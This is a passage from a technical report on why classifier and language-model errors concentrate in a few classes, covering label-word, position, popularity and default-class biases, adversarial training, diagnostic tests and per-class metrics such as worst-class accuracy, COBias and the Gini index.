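| DTD (textures) | 47 | 40 | 77.2% | 25.0% | 5 |
| SUN397 (kinds of scene) | 397 | 50 | 75.0% | 10.0% | 32 |

Average accuracy is a poor predictor of worst-class accuracy. The model has a higher average accuracy on traffic signs than on house numbers, but its accuracy on the worst class is 25 points lower for traffic signs. Its balanced accuracy on traffic signs, 94.6%, is below its average accuracy, so it does worse on the rarer signs.

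On SUN397, 10% accuracy means that the model recognized 5 of 50 images. With so few images per class, the lowest accuracy among 397 classes will be low partly by chance, but chance alone would be unlikely to put 32 classes below 50% when the average is 75%. The model was at least 90% accurate on about 97 classes.

Even so, most of the model's errors on SUN397, about 4,970 in total, came from classes between the best and the worst. The 32 classes below 50% accuracy, 8% of all classes, produced at least 830 errors, or 17%. The 97 best classes, 24% of all classes, produced at most 485, or 10%. A developer who fixed only the few weakest classes would greatly reduce the worst-class error but barely change the average.

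Within a weak class, errors can be heavily concentrated on one wrong label. In the most common confusion on SUN397, 25 of one class's 50 test images got the same wrong label. The equivalent figure was 13 of 40 on DTD, but only 17 of roughly 1,000 on MNIST.

Xia didn't test whether the merging caused these confusions or the eight separate encoders already made them. The figures come from one merged model, so they may exaggerate how unevenly errors fall in an ordinary CLIP model with further training. Class accuracies also varied most on the datasets where that training had changed the encoder in many directions (a correlation of −0.89 between how concentrated the change was and how much the classes varied). This correlation can't establish a cause, because there are only eight datasets and several of them also have very many classes.

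### Errors that recur in pairs

Generative vision-language models can be far more uneven, particularly on specialized subjects. Zhao and Yu (2026, *The Value of Being Wrong*) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model, on photographs of 200 bird species, with the list of species in the prompt. Its accuracy was 18.6% on 5,994 labelled images, about 30 per species. It got every image wrong for 77 species, so its worst-class error was 100%. CLIP also gets every image wrong in some ImageNet classes.

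The small number of images per species can't explain this. If the model had an 18.6% chance of being right on each image regardless of species, the probability of getting all 30 images of a species wrong would be 0.814 to the power of 30, or about 0.2%. We would then expect fewer than one species in 200 to have no correct answers. The model's correct answers were all in the other 123 species, where its accuracy was about 30%.

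Zhao and Yu also counted the model's mistakes by pair of true species and wrong answer. With 200 species, there are 39,800 possible pairs. The 100 most common pairs in the labelled images accounted for 45.5% of the model's mistakes on a separate validation set, and 94.2% of the mistakes there repeated a pair that had already occurred. Typical mistakes are calling a song sparrow a fox sparrow and calling a brown pelican a white pelican.

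Most of the concentration in the mistakes comes from particular species that the model mistakes for particular others. Overuse of a few species names, like the language models' overuse of "conceptual gap", explains only a small part. The researchers checked this by shuffling the wrong answers among the mistakes, which preserves how often the model gives each wrong answer but breaks the link with the true species. The 100 most common pairs of true species and wrong answer covered 42.1% of the mistakes on the labelled images before the shuffle and 10.6% after it.

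Fixed lists make such repetition much more likely. When the same model answered open-ended questions about pictures, only 3.0% of its mistakes exactly repeated an earlier pair. Much of that difference comes from wording, since "round" and "circle" count as different answers.

A model that scores zero on a species may still be able to tell it apart from others. When the prompt also contained similar photographs with their correct labels, accuracy on test images rose from 14.8% to 82.2%. Accuracy was 76.3% on the 77 species that the model had never recognized before, and works out at about 86% on the rest. The added photographs removed most of the gap between the two groups.

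### When classes come out nearly even

MNIST and EuroSAT are the clearest cases of errors falling fairly evenly across classes. In Xia's test, accuracy on the worst digit was only 2 points below the average, and accuracy on the worst type of land use was only 4 points below. Both datasets have ten classes that mostly look quite different from one another.

Some of this evenness is simple arithmetic. If the balanced error over K classes is e, the class errors add up to K × e, so no single class can have an error above that:

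worst-class error ≤ K × e

On MNIST, the average error across classes, e, is 0.93%, which limits the worst-class error to 9.3%, and the actual figure was 3.0%. On EuroSAT the limit is 15.6% and the actual figure was 5.6%. In both cases, errors were spread more evenly than the limit required, but the low average had already ruled out very large gaps between classes. The limit rises with the number of classes until it is useless. With 1,000 classes, a model with a balanced accuracy of 99.9% could still get every example of one class wrong. A high average is therefore much better evidence about the worst class in a task with four answers than in one with hundreds.

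Accuracy on *EpiBench* was broadly even across answer positions, but that is not evidence that it was even across classes.

### What attacks do to the gap

An attacker can change a model's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still labels correctly after such an attack, with a stated limit on how far each pixel may change. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and trains the model to label the altered versions correctly.

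Benz and colleagues were among the first to study how adversarial training affects individual classes. They found that class accuracies differ even when every class has the same number of training images, and that adversarial training tends to increase the differences. On CIFAR-10, the cat class was much more vulnerable than the others.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported a similar result in *To Be Robust or to Be Fair*. After adversarial training, their CIFAR-10 model was 93% accurate on ordinary images of cars and 65% on those of cats. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 67% on cars and 17% on cats, widening the gap from 28 points to 50. The attack made the model lose about a quarter of its correct answers on cars and about three quarters of those on cats.

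They explain the effect with two classes, one of which varies more than the other. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the model receives a single number for each image. This number follows a bell curve centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1 for the easy class, and one centred on +2 with a standard deviation of 2 for the hard class. The two classes are equally common, and the model answers "hard" whenever the number exceeds a threshold. An attacker can shift any number by up to 1 towards the wrong side of the threshold.

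Ordinary training looks for the threshold with the lowest average error on unaltered inputs, which is −0.34. Adversarial training looks for the one with the lowest average error under attack, which is +0.24. The resulting errors are:

| Training | Inputs | Error on easy class | Error on hard class | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | unaltered | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Ordinary | attacked | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
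| Adversarial | unaltered | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial | attacked | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

The threshold moves because the easy class is tightly packed. An attack pushes many of its examples across the old threshold, so moving the threshold away from them keeps many of them correctly classified. The hard class is spread out and has fewer examples near the threshold, so it loses fewer correct answers than the easy class gains. The move lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, but it raises the hard class's error by 10 points under attack and by almost 7 points on unaltered inputs.

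In this example, adversarial training lowers the average error, as the developer intended. Pursuing that objective also widens the gap between the classes, even when the weaker class has no shortage of training data. Real images have far more than one dimension and CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the example explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness, also produces uneven errors. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy averaged 46% but was only 23% in the worst class, so the other nine classes must have averaged about 49%. An attacker who could choose the class would succeed in 77% of attempts, compared with 54% across all classes.

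Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer. A common way to obtain one is to show that no class score can change by more than L for each unit of change in the image. If the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin m, an attacker must then alter the image by at least m / (2L) to close the gap, because he can at best lower one score and raise the other at the rate L. With a lead of 0.6 and L = 1, for instance, no alteration smaller than 0.3 can change the answer.

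*GF-Score* (2026) certifies robustness for each class separately. An average certificate can hide a weak class, just as average accuracy can. If nine classes are safe against alterations up to size 0.3 on average and the tenth only up to 0.05, the overall mean is still 0.275. The tenth class's 0.05 is also an average, so some of its images may have almost no protection.

The measured gaps between classes under attack come from image classifiers with ten classes and a strict limit on how much the attack could change each pixel. A fraudster who rewords a post faces no such limit, and a language model may be weak on different classes than an image model. The results are a good reason to test every class under attack, but we can't use them to predict how large the gap will be in a text filter.

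## Why do errors gather in a few classes?

Errors gather in a few classes for two reasons. A model may favour some answers regardless of the input, so it gets more examples of the other classes wrong. Some classes may also be harder to recognize, because their examples vary widely, their definitions overlap or the input lacks information a person would need. A developer can often remove a bias without retraining the model, but a class that is hard to recognize needs better data, clearer definitions or more informative inputs.

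### How a small bias produces a weak class

Suppose a model chooses between two classes, A and B, by giving each a score and picking the higher. The margin is the score of the true class minus the score of the other one, so the model is right when the margin is above zero. Suppose also that in both classes the margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Then:

class accuracy = Φ(mean / standard deviation) = Φ(1) = 84%

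Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Adding a constant bias of 0.5 towards A raises the mean margin to 1.5 on examples of A and lowers it to 0.5 on examples of B, so the accuracies become Φ(1.5) = 93% and Φ(0.5) = 69%. If the classes are equally common, average accuracy falls by 3 points, while accuracy on B falls by 15.

| Bias towards A | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average |
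|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 89.4% | 77.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% | 81.2% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 73.9% |
| 1.5 | 99.4% | 30.9% | 65.1% |

A small bias barely changes average accuracy because A gains almost as much as B loses. For a small bias b, average accuracy falls by roughly 0.12b², while accuracy on B falls by roughly 0.24b + 0.12b². A developer who watches only the average will therefore miss a bias until it is quite large.

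In a language model the scores are usually logarithms of probabilities, so a bias of 0.5 multiplies the odds of A by e^0.5, or about 1.65. A triage model would have a bias of this size if, for reasons unrelated to the patient's message, it gave the words "self-care" 1.65 times the probability of "emergency-referral".

A class that is hard to recognize can produce the same accuracies without any bias. If the margins on B have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, accuracy is again 84% on A and Φ(1/2) = 69% on B. When the cause is a bias of 0.5, the developer can remove it and bring both classes back to 84%. When B is more varied, the developer can make the two classes equal by shifting the scores a third of a point towards B, but both then end up at 75%, and the average drops from 76.6% to 74.8%.

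### Label words that are likely in advance

Some words appear far more often than others in a language model's training text. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) gives the example of a sentiment task with the labels "good" and "atrocious". "Good" is much more common, so the model is biased towards it regardless of what the review says. Worked examples in the prompt can add to the bias, because models also tend to favour labels that occur often among the examples or near the end of them.

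Blanking the input reveals this preference. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense kept the prompt but replaced the text to be classified with a placeholder, such as a space, "N/A" or "Lorem ipsum", and recorded the probability of each label. Dividing the probabilities for real inputs by these baselines raised the macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 36.3% to 59.5% on Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages sorted into 77 classes. This large gain shows that the preference had been causing errors. The larger 70B version also improved, so size alone had not fixed the problem.

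On AG News, which has only four topics, the same correction lowered macro-F1 from 85.3% to 78.0%. The prompt already contained an example of every class, so there may have been little bias to remove. The blank input can also be misleading when a task has a class such as "neutral" or "no hazard". That class is a sensible answer to an empty message, so a high probability for it does not prove bias.

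Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Boundary Ambiguity and Inherent Bias for Text Classification*, saw a similar preference in a confusion matrix. They gave LLaMA2-70B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, user requests from a collection with 54 classes. It chose "movies" and "convert" for many different kinds of request. The matrix doesn't show whether the model favored these classes because of their names or their meanings. A tester could check by renaming the two classes. If the model then stopped overusing them, the original names caused the preference.

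### Long and short labels

Labels often consist of several tokens, and a label's score is usually the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one, so long labels are at a disadvantage. On a set of questions from Yahoo, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that Llama 3.1 8B greatly overused short labels such as "Health" and "Sports".

Correcting for length can simply move the bias elsewhere. The usual correction takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Here is an example with made-up numbers:

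| Label | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Business & Finance | 0.06, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.37 |

The product of the token probabilities selects "Sports", but their geometric mean selects "Business & Finance", because the last two tokens are nearly certain after "Business" and raise the mean. Neither result depends much on the question. In the Yahoo experiment, the model did start to overuse "Business & Finance" after the correction for length.

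Reading only the first token creates a different problem. "Very positive" and "very negative" both begin with "very", so the tester can't tell the two classes apart, however accurate the model is. Giving every class a code of the same length removes all of these effects, but the prompt must then explain what each code means.

### Option position

In a prompt that always lists the classes in the same order, a preference for one position becomes a preference for one class. The large shifts that Zheng and colleagues measured came from models of 2023, and newer models are steadier. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked four small models 1,140 MMLU questions and rotated the options so that the right answer appeared once at every letter. They counted how often a model's choice changed, and measured how much its accuracy varied between the positions of the right answer:

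| Model | Accuracy | Questions on which the choice changed | Standard deviation of accuracy between positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 points |

The last two columns measure different things. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its choice on more than a fifth of the questions, but its changes hardly favoured any letter, so they would not make one class much weaker than the rest. When Hanna and Feng told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, it still changed its choice on 53% of the questions, but its answers no longer leaned towards particular letters, and the variation between positions fell from 5.6 points to 0.8.

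An apparent position effect can also come from the kind of answer that often appears at that position. In this set of questions, the right answer was an option such as "all of the above" 41 times, and 37 of those times it was option D. Hanna and Feng also tried a method in which GPT-4.1 mini scored each option without seeing the others, so position couldn't affect the scores. The method can't handle "all of the above", and accuracy on questions with the answer at D was only 77.4%. It rose to 82.6% when they left out the "all of the above" questions. A tester who had not rotated the options might have attributed the lower accuracy to the letter D itself.

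### Famous names

Models recall facts about famous people and places more reliably than facts about obscure ones, so a famous wrong answer might tempt them away from an obscure right one. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, built a test called PopMCQ to measure this. They took factual questions with known answers, had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, and rated the fame of every answer by its Wikipedia page views. From these they assembled several versions of each question, with the same right answer but different wrong ones. These are the accuracies on questions from MuSiQue, a set that requires combining several facts:

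| Model | Random wrong answers | All three more famous than the right one | One very famous, two moderately famous | All three less famous than the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 34.8% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 27.3% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 26.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | not given | 67.3% |
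| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | not given | 64.6% |

The effect is moderate and less regular than the paper's title suggests. Three famous wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the two large commercial models by 6 to 7 points but did not lower that of the four small ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous name is sometimes easy to rule out because it has nothing to do with the question. However, a single very famous name next to two moderately famous ones lowered the small models' accuracy by 3 to 6 points.

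The paper's finding that 99.8% of mistakes landed on a more famous answer is weak evidence for an effect of fame, because all three wrong answers in those questions were more famous than the right one. A stronger result comes from questions that five small models had first answered correctly without seeing any options. When all the alternatives were more famous, the models chose the right option only about half the time, so missing knowledge evidently doesn't explain these errors. Without the same figure for random wrong answers, though, we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy is due to fame and how much to the multiple-choice format.

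PopMCQ has no fixed list of classes. In a task with a fixed list, such as choosing among diseases or species, a famous name would compete with the same obscure names on every input, and errors could build up in the obscure classes. This is a plausible extension of the result, but PopMCQ does not test it.

### Retreat to "other" or "neutral"

Many lists include a class for doubtful cases, and a model may use it far too often. The four commercial chatbots that labelled 500 Bengali posts for *MultiSoc-4D* not only missed most of the hateful ones but overused "other" and "neutral" as well. The paper measures this with a bias ratio, which is the number of posts to which the models gave a label, averaged over the four, divided by the number to which people gave it:

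| Label | Models (mean) | People | Bias ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 387 | 316 | 1.23 |
| Other topic | 357 | 291 | 1.23 |
| Negative | 76 | 90 | 0.84 |
| International news | 11 | 24 | 0.45 |
| Technology | 8 | 20 | 0.41 |
| Positive | 37 | 94 | 0.40 |
| Sarcastic | 14 | 35 | 0.39 |
| Hateful | 14 | 46 | 0.30 |

"Neutral" and "other" covered around 60% of the posts, so an excess of about 23% in these two classes is enough to empty the small ones.

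The instructions are one likely cause. They told annotators to default to "other", "neutral" or "no" when a post was unclear, and the prompt for the models added that they should prefer neutral labels where appropriate. *MultiSoc-4D* calls the result "instruction-induced label collapse", but it has no control without the default rule, so we can't tell how much of the effect the rule produced. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the four models differed greatly in how they labelled the posts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each chose "other" for 390 to 441 posts, while Claude chose it for 169 and the human annotators for 291. Claude also labelled 231 posts negative, compared with 90 for the human annotators.

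A bias ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the ratio compares only how many posts the model and people put in a class. Claude marked 33 posts as sarcastic and people marked 35, but the two sets could be almost entirely different.

A model can pick up this weakness from labels written by another model. *MultiSoc-4D* includes tests of models trained on the chatbots' labels. When judged by the human labels for sarcasm, one based on Mistral 7B reached 93% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.48, the same scores it would get by answering "no" for all 500 posts.

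Models can also neglect the class meant for doubtful cases. In another version of the PopMCQ questions, "none of the above" was the right answer, but the models chose it only 11% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On the MuSiQue questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.2% and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 68.6%. Whether a model overuses or neglects this class therefore depends on the model and the instructions, so a developer has to measure it. In triage, the default class named in the instructions also matters, because a rule to choose "self-care" when in doubt would lead models to misclassify more emergencies.

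### Long lists of options

Accuracy falls as the list of options grows. Lu and colleagues reported that gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, was right 94.3% of the time with two options and 32.5% with 60. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models and much longer lists. In one task, the model had to pick the right diagnosis for a hospital record. GPT-5.4 scored 98.5% with 5 options, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. The small model Phi-4-mini fell from 85.0% with 5 options to 9.0% with 160.

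Adding wrong options would lower accuracy even if nothing else went wrong. If each added option had the same independent chance of beating the right answer as each of the first four wrong ones, GPT-5.4's accuracy would drop to about 55% with 160 options and 9% with 640. Its actual accuracy was higher, so the decline alone is not evidence of a special weakness with long lists.

With 160 diagnoses to choose from, Llama-3.1-8B chose 81% of its answers from the first fifth of the list and 1% from the last fifth, although the right answers were spread evenly. It was therefore right on at most about 5% of the cases whose correct answer was in the last fifth. The larger Qwen3-30B chose 46% of its answers from the first fifth. The order of the list changed from case to case in this experiment. If a developer keeps the same order every time, the classes at the end will have a very high error rate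 only because of their position.

Lin and colleagues checked two other explanations, low option numbers and prompt length. When they reversed the numbering so that the earliest options had the highest numbers, the models still tended to choose early options, so the tendency depends on position in the list and not on low numbers. They also kept the options the same and added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text. On the diagnosis task, this lowered scores by 1 to 8.5 points, much less than the 76 points that Phi-4-mini lost when the list grew.

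They also found that the margin between the right answer's score and that of the best wrong answer shrank as the list grew, mostly because the right answer's score fell. In the two-class example, a longer list corresponds to a lower mean margin, so a bias that was harmless with five options can sharply reduce a class's accuracy. If the mean margin is 3 instead of 1, a bias of 0.5 lowers the weaker class's accuracy by only half a percentage point.

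### Class names that do not fit the pictures

CLIP and similar models compare an image with a caption for each class, so a class can fail because its caption describes its pictures poorly. The original ImageNet list contains the name "crane" twice, once for the bird and once for the machine. If both classes had the same caption, their text vectors would be identical, so the classifier would score them equally on every image and could only choose between them by an arbitrary rule.

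Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, looked at CLIP's weakest ImageNet classes. With the bare class name as the caption, the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP was right on 64.1% of all images but got every image wrong in ten classes. Better captions raised the average more reliably than they helped these classes:

| Caption | Accuracy on all images | Mean accuracy on the worst 10 classes | Mean accuracy on the worst 100 classes |
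|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 64.1% | 0.0% | 14.7% |
| "A photo of a" + class name | 66.8% | 3.2% | 20.9% |
| Average over many templates | 68.2% | 1.2% | 21.3% |

Averaging over many templates raised overall accuracy by 1.5 points compared with the template "A photo of a", but lowered accuracy on the worst ten classes. With the averaged templates, the larger ViT-L/14 version reached 75.4% overall but only 3.2% on its worst ten classes.

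To find the cause, Shao and colleagues calculated how similar the images of each class are to every caption. Write H(i, j) for the mean similarity between the images of class i and the caption of class j. The class-wise matching margin is:

CMM(i) = H(i, i) − the largest H(i, j) over all other classes j

If pictures of class i have a mean similarity of 0.29 to their own caption and 0.31 to the caption of class j, CMM(i) is −0.02, and CLIP will probably label most of them j. A margin can be low because the caption of class i matches its pictures badly, which makes H(i, i) low, or because a similar class has a caption that fits them equally well, which makes H(i, j) high. Across more than 200 templates and eight datasets, templates with better margins in the weakest classes also tended to have higher accuracy in those classes.

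Shao and colleagues used these margins in a two-step repair. First, they had GPT-3 write detailed descriptions of the classes with the lowest margins and averaged CLIP's similarity to those descriptions. Then they combined the caption templates, giving more weight to those with better margins in the weakest tenth of the classes and discarding the lower half of the templates. Mean accuracy rose to 5.2% on the worst ten classes and to 24.0% on the worst hundred.

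The repair's 5.2% is a large gain over 0% but a small one over the 3.2% from the ordinary caption "A photo of a". ImageNet's usual test set has 50 images per class, so the worst ten classes contain 500 images. The model gets 16 of these right with the ordinary caption and 26 with the repair. The ten classes may differ between the two, because each method's worst ten are picked separately.

Part of the reason may be that the method has no true labels, so it groups the images by CLIP's predictions and calculates the margins from those groups. If CLIP rarely predicts a class, that class's group will contain few images, and perhaps none that belong there. The margins are therefore least reliable for the classes that most need improvement. There may also be no description in words that would separate some of these classes for this model.

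The problem also affects newer models than the 2021 CLIP model in this study. In Zhao and Yu's test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a generative model from 2025, failed to recognize any images of 77 bird species, but it recognized most images of them once the prompt included labelled photographs. This suggests that the model could distinguish the species visually but had not linked the differences to the species' names.

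### Classes that are rare in the training data

A model sometimes fails to connect a name with a picture because it has seldom seen the two together. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares CLIP's accuracy on a class with how often the class appeared in the training data, for five versions of the model and four training sets. Each tenfold increase in frequency raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) also reports a strong correlation between frequency and accuracy for open versions of CLIP.

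*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports only a weak correlation between class frequency and accuracy, and good accuracy on some rare classes. Despite the apparent contradiction, both findings can be true, because *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* averages accuracy over groups of classes with similar frequency, which hides the differences within each group. For instance, if the correlation over single classes is 0.3, it rises to about 0.9 over groups of 50. Frequency therefore helps explain why rare classes do worse as a whole, but it doesn't reliably predict which class will be the worst.

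In *Exploring Vision-Language Models for Imbalanced Learning*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence that frequency can cause the failure. They kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained a new final layer on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have many training images and others have very few. The test set had the same number of images for each class.

| Method | All classes | Common classes | Rarest classes |
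|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with captions | 70.5% | 82.0% | 69.6% |
| New final layer | 67.4% | 87.3% | 19.0% |
| All of the encoder retrained as well | 68.5% | 83.0% | 39.9% |

Although the new layer received the same image vectors as before, accuracy on the rarest classes fell by 51 points, while overall accuracy fell by 3. Much of this loss comes from the bias described in the two-class example. A classifier learns how common each class was in training, and ideally adds the logarithm of the ratio of the class frequencies to its scores. With 500 images of one class and 5 of another, the common class starts with an advantage of log(100) = 4.6. This advantage is correct if the classes are equally imbalanced in use, but very harmful otherwise. The rest of the loss probably comes from too few images to learn what the rare class looks like.

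For generative models, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, ruled out other explanations one at a time. LLaVA-7B named the right ImageNet class 22.8% of the time, compared with 74.8% for CLIP. Rewording the question made almost no difference (21.6%). Shortening the list of classes narrowed the gap to CLIP but did not close it, even with two classes. Choosing the class name to which the model gave the highest probability, instead of requiring it to write the exact name, raised accuracy to 35.3%.

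Zhang and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the vectors in the model's last layer, which was right 76.9% of the time. The last layer therefore contained the information needed to tell the classes apart, but the model could not turn it into the right name. Training LLaVA on ImageNet questions and answers brought its accuracy to 85.7%. They also found a strong correlation between how often a class appeared in the model's training data and the model's accuracy on that class. These results make a lack of labelled examples the most likely cause, at least for a small model of that period.

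### Causes that remain when the bias is gone

Some classes stay weak even when every class has the same number of training examples and the model isn't biased toward any label. ImageNet's training set has roughly the same number of images per class, but ResNet-50's accuracy ranges from 100% on its best class to 16% on its worst (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*).

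They connect this with how much the examples vary. For every class they took the vectors that the network computes from its images and measured their spread:

spread of class k = mean of ‖φ(x) − μ(k)‖² over the images x of class k

Here φ(x) is the vector of image x and μ(k) is the mean vector of the class. Classes with low accuracy had a larger spread, as in the two-class example with a standard deviation of 2. Zhu and colleagues use the spread to set the margin required for each class in training. The correlation does not show whether a large spread causes low accuracy. Images of a class such as "restaurant" may really vary a lot, but the network may also scatter the images of a class because it has failed to learn what they have in common.

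Errors can also come from the list of answers itself, when the definitions of two classes overlap. Banking77 contains both "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate", and a customer's question about when his card will come could reasonably belong in either. Lu and colleagues found that every model they tested, including those with 70 billion parameters or more, was less accurate when the options were similar than when they were chosen at random. Shifting the scores can only change which of the two classes receives the errors. The remedy is to merge the classes or rewrite their definitions, provided that the classes do not call for different actions.

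When the input lacks the necessary information, even a perfect model will make errors. The margins between the possible answers are also smaller, so a slight preference for one of them is more likely to decide the result, as with the unfinished maths transcript that all three models labelled "conceptual gap".

### Telling the causes apart

A tester can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time and remeasuring accuracy on the same examples from the weak class. Wrong reference labels can be mistaken for any of these causes, so it makes sense to check some of the supposed errors by hand first.

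| Suspected cause | What to change | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Label word likely in advance | Blank the input, then swap the names of two classes and redefine them in the prompt | The model favours one label without any input, and the preference follows the word |
| Label length | Give every class a code with the same number of tokens | Long labels no longer do worse |
| Option position | Rotate the list | The weakness moves to whichever class takes over the position |
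| Famous names | Replace the names with codes and short descriptions | The model chooses the famous answer less often |
| Retreat to a default class | Remove the instruction about doubtful cases but keep the class | The model uses the default class less and the small classes recover |
| Long list | Offer the true class with four random others, in random order | The class recovers to about the level of the rest |
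| Poor class name for images | Replace the caption vector with the mean vector of some labelled images | Accuracy rises without any change to the image encoder |
| Rarity in training data | Train a final layer on equally many images of every class | The rare class catches up |
| Widely varying examples | Add a constant to the score of the class | Accuracy on it rises, but the other classes lose heavily |
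| Overlapping definitions | Remove the most similar class from the list | Most of the errors disappear |
| Missing information | Show specialists the same input, then the full record | They fail on the input and succeed with the record |

Several of these changes affect more than one cause. Codes of equal length remove the influence of word frequency, label length and fame together, so finding out which of them mattered requires reintroducing them separately, for example with ordinary words that all have two tokens. Codes can also lower accuracy on every class, because the model must look up what each one means, so the gap between the weak class and the others is more informative than the weak class's accuracy alone.

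Adding a constant to each class's score is the most direct way to tell a bias from a class that is hard to recognize. The tester chooses the constants on one set of labelled examples and checks them on another. If the weak class gains far more than the others lose, as in the two-class example where 69% and 93% became 84% and 84%, bias was the main problem. If the gains and losses are about equal, the scores contain too little information to separate the classes, and the tester should look at the examples, the definitions and the input.

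On small models, rotating the answer options changes the model's choice on a fifth to a half of all questions, even when no position has a clear advantage. A tester who renames a class and shuffles the list in the same run could easily mistake this instability for an effect of the name. Running each version of the prompt under every rotation and comparing the averages is safer.

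## Which metrics show that failures are concentrated?

Worst-class accuracy and the mean accuracy of the few weakest classes directly measure how badly a model does on its worst classes. Standard deviation, COBias and the Gini index measure only how much accuracy differs between classes, so a model that is equally bad at every class gets a perfect score. To see which labels the misclassified examples receive, a tester also needs each class's precision and the confusion matrix.

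In the formulas below, A(i) is the accuracy on class i, K is the number of classes and M is balanced accuracy. Class i has n(i) test examples, and the model labels n(i, i) of them correctly. It assigns label i to p(i) test examples in total.

| Metric | Formula | Range | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | smallest A(i) | 0 to 100% | Every class except the weakest |
| Mean of the worst k classes | sum of the k smallest A(i), divided by k | 0 to 100% | Differences among those k, and all the other classes |
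| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) over classes | mean error of the worst fraction α of classes | 0 to 100% | The same, with k = αK |
| Balanced accuracy | M = sum of all A(i), divided by K | 0 to 100%; guessing gives 100%/K | A strong class can hide a weak one |
| Macro-F1 | mean over classes of 2n(i, i) / (p(i) + n(i)) | 0 to 100% | Whether the model misses a class or overuses it |
| Standard deviation | square root of the mean of (A(i) − M)² | 0 to 50 points | How high the accuracies are |
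| COBias | mean gap between A(i) and A(j) over all pairs of classes | 0 to 100 points for two classes; the maximum approaches 50 as K grows | How high the accuracies are |
| Gini index | mean gap over all K² ordered pairs, divided by 2M | 0 to 1 − 1/K | How high the accuracies are |

### Three models compared

Take three made-up models, each tested on three classes, and name them by their class accuracies:

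| Metric | 90/90/60 | 100/70/70 | 60/60/60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Mean of the worst two classes | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Standard deviation | 14.1 points | 14.1 points | 0 |
| COBias | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |
| Gini index | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |

The first two models tie on four of the six metrics, although the weakest class is 10 points lower in 90/90/60. Both have a mean accuracy of 80%, but 90/90/60 has two classes 10 points above the mean and one 20 points below, while the other model has the reverse. Standard deviation, COBias and the Gini index depend on the size of the gaps, not their direction, so one very weak class counts the same as one very strong class.

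All three measures of spread are zero, their best possible value, for a model with class accuracies of 60/60/60. Yet that model is no better than a 90/90/60 model on any class, and it is 30 points worse on two. Worst-class accuracy doesn't separate the two models because it is 60% for both, but balanced accuracy is 60% for the first and 80% for the second.

With two classes, testers sometimes rescale balanced accuracy to Youden's J, the sum of the two class accuracies minus 1. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for language models that judge other models' answers, because it doesn't depend on how common each class is. Like balanced accuracy, though, J doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in one class. Class accuracies of 95% and 25% give J = 0.2, and so do 60% and 60%.

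### How COBias and the Gini index are related

Lin and You derived COBias, short for "contextual oddity bias", from the confusion matrix. They call the wrong label that a class receives most often its "odd class", and they first measured the accuracy gap between each class and its odd class. They then extended this to all pairs:

COBias = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ |A(i) − A(j)|, summed over all pairs with i < j

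*Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index In Prompt-based Classification* gives this formula for the Gini index:

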